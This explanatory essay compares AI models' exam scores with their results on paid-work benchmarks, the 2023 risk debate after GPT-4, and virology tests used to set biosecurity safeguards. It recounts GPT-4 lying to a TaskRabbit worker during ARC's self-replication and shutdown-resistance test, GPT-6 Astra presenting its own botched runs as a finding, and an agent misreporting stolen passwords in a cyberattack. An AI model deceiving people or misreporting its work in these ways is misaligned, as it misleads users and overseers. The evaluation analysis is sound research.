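OpenAI's test of paid work gave much more favourable results in the same month. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on the work of 44 occupations, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts in each occupation compared a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best models approached the professionals in quality. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the choice of tasks, since GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The evidence available in October 2025 therefore put AI either near human level at paid work or near zero, depending on the test.

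*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) mostly does without human judges. The team started from the US government's classification of occupations, dropped those whose main work isn't digital, and recruited more than 250 experts across 55 fields. Most of the tasks come from projects the experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The team released only about a tenth of the 1,490 tasks, to limit contamination.

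The agent works on a virtual computer with the professional software installed. A script then scores the agent's files, usually by comparing them with the expert's version, which the agent can't see. In many tasks, the agent must meet a condition before it can earn any marks. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is. A model judges a minority of the outputs, such as video clips, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

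GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had the best overall result, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It got full marks on none of the 38 hardest tasks, and the best set-ups on those tasks got full marks on one. Partial credit was much easier to get. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7% of the marks but got full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on work that Epoch AI's employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. The study covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces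 of work if an employee had submitted it.

Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

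The 17 points come from a handful of tasks at one research organisation, so they may not describe other workplaces. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a different test of work, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or by an official list of occupations, and prefer fields where they expect the best models to matter most. That choice is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but it makes the result a poor guide to ordinary office work.

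### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures work by how long it takes people. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds on half of tasks.

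Leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

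Succeeding half the time is a low standard for paid work. If β is 1 (chosen here for simplicity), a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 27-hour horizon also applies to tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't mean that a model can replace somebody for three working days. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart online often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The definition of the horizon doesn't support that claim without further evidence.

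Collecting human results to compare with AI is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### The same models on exams and at work

Here are exam and work results for the same models from roughly the same period:

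| Model | Exam | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 97.2%, Japanese medical exam | 0.8%, Remote Labor Index |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 96.3%, Japanese medical exam | 1.7%, Remote Labor Index |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 95.6%, Japanese medical exam | 2.1%, Remote Labor Index |
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | A-minus or better on 7 of 8 law school finals | 24.0%, Agents' Last Exam |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | 97.6%, FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 21%, Remote Labor Index |
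| Claude Opus 5.5 (autumn 2026) | 68%, HLE-Diamond | about 21%, Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 74.2%, Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 41.3%, Remote Labor Index |

The three models from 2025 rank in opposite orders on the exam and on freelance work. This is probably chance, since their freelance scores amount to only two, four and five projects. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tie on freelance work, but their exam scores can't be compared because they took different exams.

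The percentages in the two columns aren't in the same units either. Each test's designers chose its difficulty, and easier freelance projects would have narrowed the gap without any change in the models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. So the table doesn't show how far behind models are at paid work. It does show that people who expected excellent exam results to come with acceptable freelance work were badly wrong in 2025.

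### Too long, too vague or unchecked

One explanation for the low work scores is that the tasks are long, which gives agents more chances to make a mistake. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability *q*²⁰. An agent with *q* = 0.83 would complete about 2.5% of such projects, and one with *q* = 0.96 would complete about 44%. A modest gain in reliability on each requirement could therefore account for most of a year's improvement on the Remote Labor Index.

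Users' experience fits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses and recommends it for long, complex or difficult tasks. Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, which are often long, complex and difficult.

But length can't be the whole explanation. The best models METR has tested have a horizon more than twice as long as the median freelance project, yet the best reported agent still fails more than half of those projects. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, by cause. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of domain knowledge. An agent would often write an improvised script when a professional would have used a specialised program.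 Models of this kind do well on knowledge exams, so the missing knowledge may be the sort that people learn on the job and exams don't test.

The second explanation is that clients leave many requirements unstated. Exam questions include all the requirements, but a client who orders a logo doesn't add that it should look professional. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed marking checklists often didn't work, because an agent could meet every listed requirement and still produce something no client would accept. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the agents' deliverables. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for charts, but the model still produced a graphic crammed with information, where Epoch's own designer had drawn a simple one. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, as we would expect if missing information is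 part of the problem.

Agents' Last Exam is a good check on whether unstated requirements are the main obstacle, because its reviewers made sure that each task came with enough context and a checkable result. Agents still mostly didn't do well on it. Many freelance projects also failed for reasons other than unstated requirements. Agents delivered corrupted files in 17.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%, including eight-second videos when the brief had specified eight minutes.

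The third explanation is that models are bad at judging their own output. A person would notice that a video lasted only eight seconds by playing it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in projects that someone has to look at or try out, such as buildings and games. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In the November study, models preferred their own work to better work by people.

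Humanity's Last Exam had measured a version of this weakness in early 2025. Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence in every answer, sorted the answers into groups by confidence, and calculated

error = √( Σ (share of answers in group) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

A model that always gives its confidence as 90% and gets 8% of the answers right has a calibration error of 82 points. o1's was 83. Few people quoted this number, but it may have been a better warning about the model's usefulness at work than its accuracy score.

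The third explanation has the most support, partly because it helps explain the first. Suppose the agent with 20 requirements meets each one 95% of the time at the first attempt. It would complete 36% of its projects without checking its work, and 90% if it caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes. Long tasks are therefore much less of a problem for someone who notices errors along the way. The results in mathematics, where Lean can reject a wrong proof, also support this explanation. A direct test would give agents a reliable checker for ordinary freelance projects and measure how much their scores rise. Few such checkers exist, so Mazeika and colleagues had to use people.

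### A delay, or a different ability

On one view, the gap is only a delay, because models learn to answer hard questions a year or two before they can do the corresponding work. The best evidence for this is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance work. The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10. On Humanity's Last Exam the odds rose 33-fold, but over 22 months and with the help of tools, so performance on freelance work was, if anything, catching up.

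Agents were already improving when nearly all of them were still failing. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators choose the better of two agents' attempts at the same project, which gives each agent a rating even if it never succeeds. Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones.

The opposing view is that exams and work tests measure different abilities, which happened to improve together because developers were working on both. Its best evidence is the pair of models that nearly tie on Epoch's index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks. If work scores trailed exam scores by the same delay for every model, the two would have scored similarly on those tasks. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools teach to the SAT, which raises the score more than the ability.

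Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though people judge the work by eye. Supporters of this view might instead expect progress to stall where software can't check the results. They could cite Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics and warns that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

The delay view has done better as a forecast for the field as a whole. Anyone who concluded from the 2.5% in 2025 that exam success had no bearing on work would have been surprised within about a year. The other view is more useful to an employer, who has to choose a particular model for a particular job and can't tell from exam scores how long the delay will be. The delay has already ended for one basic chart-making task at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed it from their study because Fable 5.1 usually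 gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The Remote Labor Index covers only part of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with a client or working in a team, and they note that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, but only for tasks that people do at a computer, which he points out are just one part of most jobs.

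## The debate on near-term risk after GPT-4's exam results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, none of these tests of paid work existed. People who wanted to judge what the model meant for jobs, crime or human control of AI had a table of exam results, OpenAI's list of risks, and whatever they had seen ChatGPT do since November. The exam scores play a smaller part in the documents from that spring's alarm over AI than the attention they got would suggest.

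### What the pause letter cited

The best-known of those documents is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

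The text of the letter doesn't mention exams, but a footnote to its claim that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" cites OpenAI's technical report, which contains the exam table, and a Microsoft paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The exam scores were therefore part of the support for the claim. The technical report also has results on common sense, reading comprehension and programming, and the footnote doesn't single out any of these results.

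The letter cites twelve works for its separate claim that such systems pose profound risks. Eleven date from before 2023 and so are not based on GPT-4. The twelfth is *GPTs are GPTs*, a labour study.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the institute answered readers who thought the letter fed AI hype. It repeated that AI was human-competitive at many tasks, but none of its examples of harm involved an exam. One was a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated novel biochemical weapons. In another, GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. This happened during a test of autonomy, which GPT-4 failed overall.

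### Exams in the press, in Congress and in "Sparks"

The scores were much more prominent in the press. The day after the launch, Capelouto (2023) reported a series of them on the news site Semafor in *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The article also noted that GPT-4 had made no progress on English essays, and quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, who concluded that "Humans aren't replaceable." Capelouto recalled that ChatGPT had already made headlines by passing law school tests, the medical licensing exam and MBA finals. Exam results therefore helped make ChatGPT famous, so their influence is hard to separate from that of its popularity.

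In Congress, a demonstration got more attention than any exam score. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on 16 May 2023 by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and software read aloud in a clone of his voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that systems like GPT-4 were "good at doing tasks, not jobs". One hearing is not enough to establish what persuaded legislators in general.

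*Sparks*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, was published on the letter's date. The researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 and thought it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at about human level or above. They reported that it scored about 80% on multiple-choice medical licensing questions and over 70% on bar exam questions. But they considered standard benchmarks a poor test of their claim, because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training. They preferred tasks they had made up, such as drawing a unicorn in a language for technical diagrams, or explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

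Bubeck and colleagues shared the exam sceptics' worry about contamination but reached the opposite conclusion. Their own method had a different weakness, because they chose the tasks, judged many of the answers informally, and used a version of the model that nobody outside could run. They also found that GPT-4 was bad at problems that require planning ahead.

### A labour study with an exam chart

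Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Their first figure is OpenAI's exam chart, which they offer as a sign of how quickly models were improving. The estimates themselves use no exam scores. The researchers produced them as follows:

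1. They took 19,265 work tasks from a US database of occupations.
2. People, and separately GPT-4, sorted the tasks into three groups. A task was directly exposed (E1) if a model like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, exposed with extra software (E2) if that would need a product built on the model, and otherwise not exposed.
3. For each occupation they calculated E1 + 0.5 × E2, using the share of tasks in each group.

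An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed with software, would score 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs relying on writing were more exposed, and that jobs relying on science and critical thinking were less so. The exam results might have suggested the opposite, since GPT-4 got the top mark in AP Biology and 2 out of 5 in both AP English exams. But laboratory jobs include many tasks that no exam covers, and even a mediocre draft can save a writer time.

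The exam scores could have indirectly influenced the labellers, who had to imagine what a model could do. However, the hired labellers had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, which gave them better evidence than a table of exam scores. Their judgements were still uncertain. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that group, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The results also depended heavily on the assumption about software. By the human labels, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to existing models alone, and up to 49% had at least half exposed once the researchers allowed for other software tools.

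Exposure also doesn't mean job loss, because the measure doesn't distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when these effects would occur.

OpenAI linked exams to jobs more directly in GPT-4's system card. It expected the model to affect even work that takes years of education, such as legal services, and cited a study of how ChatGPT did on law school exams.

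### Forecasts before and after GPT-4

Opinion about AI timelines did move a great deal around this time, and the forecasting website Metaculus kept a record. Since January 2020 it has asked when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. A reply to Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, lists the conditions, which a single system has to meet:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which a judge has to mistake it for a person
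- score at least 90% on a test of common sense such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics (a score of 600 in 2016) from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT Math, comfortably above 600, though OpenAI supplied images only where a question needed them and outsiders couldn't count the SAT papers in the training data. It just missed the WinoGrande condition, with 87.5%. Because the system must meet every condition, the date depends on the last one:

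T = max(T_Turing, T_common sense, T_SAT, T_game)

An SAT result can directly bring T forward only if people had expected the SAT to come last. That was unlikely, because GPT-3.5 had already scored 590.

Most of the change in the forecast also came too early for GPT-4 to have caused it. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median was 2050 in early 2020 and still October 2042 about a year before GPT-4. It then fell by about ten years in April 2022. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the size of the drop puzzling, since that month's new models seemed no more exciting than several earlier ones. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median as 2028 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Nine days after ChatGPT's release, it was 30 October 2027, the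 date in the title of the blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong reported a date a little over two years away. The Decoder's article, also from 2023, gives January 2026. The median had therefore moved from October 2042 to a date about 15 years earlier by the December after ChatGPT's release, and had moved about two years closer by the weeks after GPT-4's. Two years was still a large change for a date that had been less than five years away.

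The dates alone can't show how much of those two years was due to the exams, because paying customers could use GPT-4 on the day OpenAI published the scores, and Microsoft had put a version of the model into its Bing search engine the month before. An experiment could have separated the effect of seeing the scores from the effect of using the model by giving some forecasters the exam table and others an hour with GPT-4.

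These forecasts may also not deserve much weight. In another reply to Leong, Vasco Grilo reported that Metaculus users' forecasts on 13 questions about AI, made a year before the answers were known, had an average squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was still open on Metaculus in September 2025, with a median forecast of 16 April 2027. Two models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, so the SAT mathematics requirement was hardly what kept the question open.

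### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers' views shifted too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and compared their answers with those from a smaller 2022 survey.

| Milestone (50% chance) | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
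| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |

The dates are hard to take literally. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet researchers' answers put them about 70 years apart. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability expected the first milestone in 17 years, while the answers of those asked to name a probability for a given year implied 34. But the change between surveys is more informative, because even 34 years is less than the 37 in the 2022 survey, and the forecast had changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

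ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, the first two Claude models and the pause letter all came out between the two surveys, so their results can't isolate the effect of the exam scores. Answers to narrower questions changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it became later. The shift would probably have been larger and more consistent if respondents had simply concluded from GPT-4's results that everything would arrive sooner.

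### Good at exams and bad at surviving alone

GPT-4's system card includes a test result that suggests less capability than the model's exam scores do. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to the model. ARC put GPT-4 into a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down.

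ARC tested parts of this as separate tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In the TaskRabbit episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Despite that success, ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task.

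The finding was preliminary because ARC tested only early versions of GPT-4 and could not give them extra training for the task. The version OpenAI released had a longer context window and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need further tests.

A model can score well on exams and still have little ability to act on its own. A wrong answer to one exam question doesn't affect the next, but a program that has to rent a server, install software and earn money needs every step to work. If each step succeeded three quarters of the time, about GPT-4's success rate on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, ten in a row would succeed about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), unless the program noticed its failures and tried again. GPT-4 was poorly equipped to do that because it could hold only a limited amount of text at once and sometimes made things up.

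Which result mattered more depends on the risk. ARC's test was far more relevant to the risk of an AI escaping human control, because the bar exam doesn't test skills such as running a server. The exam scores were better evidence about risks in which a person acts and the model supplies knowledge, but direct tests were more informative even there. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, even though essays were among its weaker exam results.

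In 2023, GPT-4 was more useful to fraudsters than to skilled hackers. Hacking requires both knowledge and the ability to apply it, and outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a piece of code but was bad at writing programs to exploit them. It could, however, draft convincing phishing emails if someone gave it background on the target.

### The best case for each side

Those who took the exam scores as a warning were alarmed by the rate of improvement, and their argument did not depend on the percentiles being accurate. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, and any flaws in the exam as a measure of legal skill applied to both models. OpenAI had done no training specifically for the exams, yet scores rose in subjects as different as calculus and wine. GPT-4 also passed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam much sooner than Bommarito and Katz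 had predicted. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models but wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. On this view, waiting for a model that could do real damage would leave too little time to prepare.

Sceptics answered that if exams mostly reward knowledge, which is what language models are best at, then a fast rise in scores shows fast progress in the easiest part of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the bar exam mostly rewards knowledge, and ARC's result fitted the sceptics' conclusion. There was also little reason to fear for lawyers' jobs, because the exam leaves out so much of a lawyer's work. Two days after Leong's post, a commenter called titotal predicted, with similar scepticism, that there would be no AGI for ten years, that an AI bubble would grow and then deflate or burst, and that deep learning would fail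 to take hold where data are scarce or errors do serious damage.

Forecasters with good records had also been sceptical. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. AI experts gave 9%, though there were only five of them. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so these figures don't show how either group responded to the exams.

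### How the predictions had fared by December 2026

The people who worried about the rate of change were closer to the truth about autonomous agents. ARC's finding was probably right about the models it tested but poorly predicted what their successors could do. By November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the best reported score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%. Both figures depend on carrying out long series of steps, which GPT-4 could not do reliably, though neither measures whether a model could copy itself and stay running.

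The 2023 pause letter warned that malicious actors could use these systems, and that general warning proved sound. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model also reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Nobody could have predicted the timing or form of such an attack from GPT-4's exam scores.

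The largest forecasting error in the 2023 survey was too cautious. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three years later. The exam table would not have helped them predict this, since GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10.

The sceptics' view has held up better on jobs, since mass unemployment had not arrived by the end of 2026. That doesn't prove the pause letter or Eloundou and colleagues wrong, because the letter asked whether we should automate away all the jobs but gave no date, and Eloundou and colleagues made no forecast of job losses. Anyone who expected GPT-4 to replace lawyers because it passed the bar exam was wrong, at least about the timing. OpenAI's milder expectation that AI would affect legal services has come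 true, mainly through tools that help lawyers work faster.

Early studies of employment disagree about whether AI has had smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and found essentially no change in pay or hours up to 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The two results are compatible if employers cut back on hiring beginners before they change anyone's pay. The American study partly used exposure scores from Eloundou's team, so the task-by-task method has proved useful for identifying which occupations to study. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic,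 could explain some of the fall in employment.

Titotal's predictions have had mixed results. The prediction of ten years without AGI can't be confirmed until 2033. But deep learning has taken hold in some fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Law firms pay for AI tools, and a network of clinics in Nairobi has built GPT-4o into its medical records.

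## A virology exam and judgements about biological risk

Exam scores played a modest part in the risk debate of 2023, but by 2025 developers were using a virology exam to help decide which safeguards a new model needed. They feared that a language model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so developers test what a model knows and whether it helps people write plans, and outside researchers have tested whether it helps beginners with harmless laboratory work.

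### Questions from the laboratory bench

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, has 322 multiple-choice questions, many of them with images. Its makers worked at the Center for AI Safety, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC (Chow, *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*). Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the test, and Laura Hiscott write in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that 57 virologists helped to develop the questions, often from problems in their own experiments. Virologists with doctorates checked the questions, and the team tried to avoid any that a web search could answer (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #52*). The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

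The virology exam tests troubleshooting because models already did well on theory. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on an older test of hazardous textbook knowledge, compared with 60% for experts, but that test did not measure whether it could help someone with laboratory work. Published methods seldom explain why an experiment has gone wrong, but a student can ask a supervisor who has seen the problem before. A model that could take the supervisor's place would remove a real obstacle for someone working alone and in secret.

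In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) also found VCT more informative than the other common biology tests. In one of those tests, models must find errors that the examiners planted in published protocols, although a real user could look up the correct version.

The researchers gave each expert questions from the expert's own speciality, leaving out any that the expert had helped to write or review. Even with internet access, the experts averaged only 22.1%. The marking is strict, since a candidate has to select every correct option and no wrong ones. Suppose each question had five options, and a candidate judged each option correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of a mark would then be *q*⁵:

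- 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22
- 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, about double the experts' score. On these simplified assumptions, it judged 85% of the options correctly, compared with 74% for the experts.

o3 beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own fields. GPT-4o, which had been in public use since 2024, beat 53%. These percentiles are harder to dismiss than GPT-4's on the bar exam, because the norm group consisted of specialists and not of people retaking a test they had failed. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% that summer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

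### Stronger safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. They include software that monitors conversations and blocks help with biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use weapons of mass destruction, and for a model that Anthropic has not yet established is far enough below that level of capability.

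The model's system card, by Anthropic, divides tests into two kinds. A *rule-out* test is meant to show that a model falls below a dangerous level of ability, and a *rule-in* test that it has reached one. Most of the tests were of the first kind, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. Four of the biology results were:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
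|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | concern from 22.1%, the expert average | above it | above it |
| Questions on biological weapons | concern from 27 of 33 answered better than experts | 17 | 17 |
| Two long virology tasks | below 50% rules the risk out, above 80% rules it in | 55% and 64% | 83% and 72% |
| Trial of people writing plans | up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times is a significant risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |

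The VCT results cannot have decided which protections each model received. Both models beat the expert average, as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had, and Anthropic called the test saturated, yet it released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections. The weapons questions didn't distinguish the two models either.

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made critical errors. The ratio between the two averages, 2.53, was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the risk out. That caution seems right for such small groups, since a control average of 22% would have put the ratio over the limit. Ho and Berg find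 the upper threshold of five times the control average puzzling, because five times 25% is 125% and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. The system card also gives a raw figure of 0.8 as an alternative.

Anthropic's announcement says that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it had decided to apply them before finishing the assessment. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

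OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict misuse. It still rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that could give meaningful help to novices with basic training, although o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software, as "High", while acknowledging in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards that followed included refusals, expert review of flagged requests and closer monitoring (Fortune, 2025).

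The clearest effect of VCT itself was at xAI, which added safeguards because of the paper, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Ruling a risk out

A rule-out test assumes that knowledge is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. A model without the knowledge to fix a failed experiment can't explain the fix to anyone, but even a user who gets good advice from a model needs the skill, materials and time to act on it. Ho and Berg therefore take a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and consider a high score highly ambiguous.

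A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one in five new models could give dangerous help. Suppose also that 98% of those models would pass a knowledge test, and that 60% of the harmless models would pass it too. Then

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1%

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

A fail cuts the probability from 20% to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to 29%.

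A failing score is reassuring only if dangerous models almost never fail, and poor elicitation can make them fail. If a bad set-up made 30% of the dangerous models fail, and nothing else changed, a model that failed would still have a 16% chance of being dangerous. Refusals can have this effect. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens, but scored very well on the few it answered. A tester who counted the refusals as wrong answers would have concluded that the model could answer almost none of the questions, although someone who got around its safeguards might have got many correct answers.

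The threshold can also be too high. Anthropic compared models with the average specialist, but a beginner could learn a lot from a model that knew less than a specialist. A score just below 22.1% would not have ruled out useful help. VCT also covers only virology, so it can't rule out broader biological risks. A result can go out of date if people build better tools around the model after its release.

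By 2025 the usual problem was simply that leading models no longer failed the tests. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described next argues that developers could once point to models doing worse than experts to help rule out risks. Models now do better than experts on most biology tests, so these tests are not enough to rule out risks.

### Eight weeks at the bench

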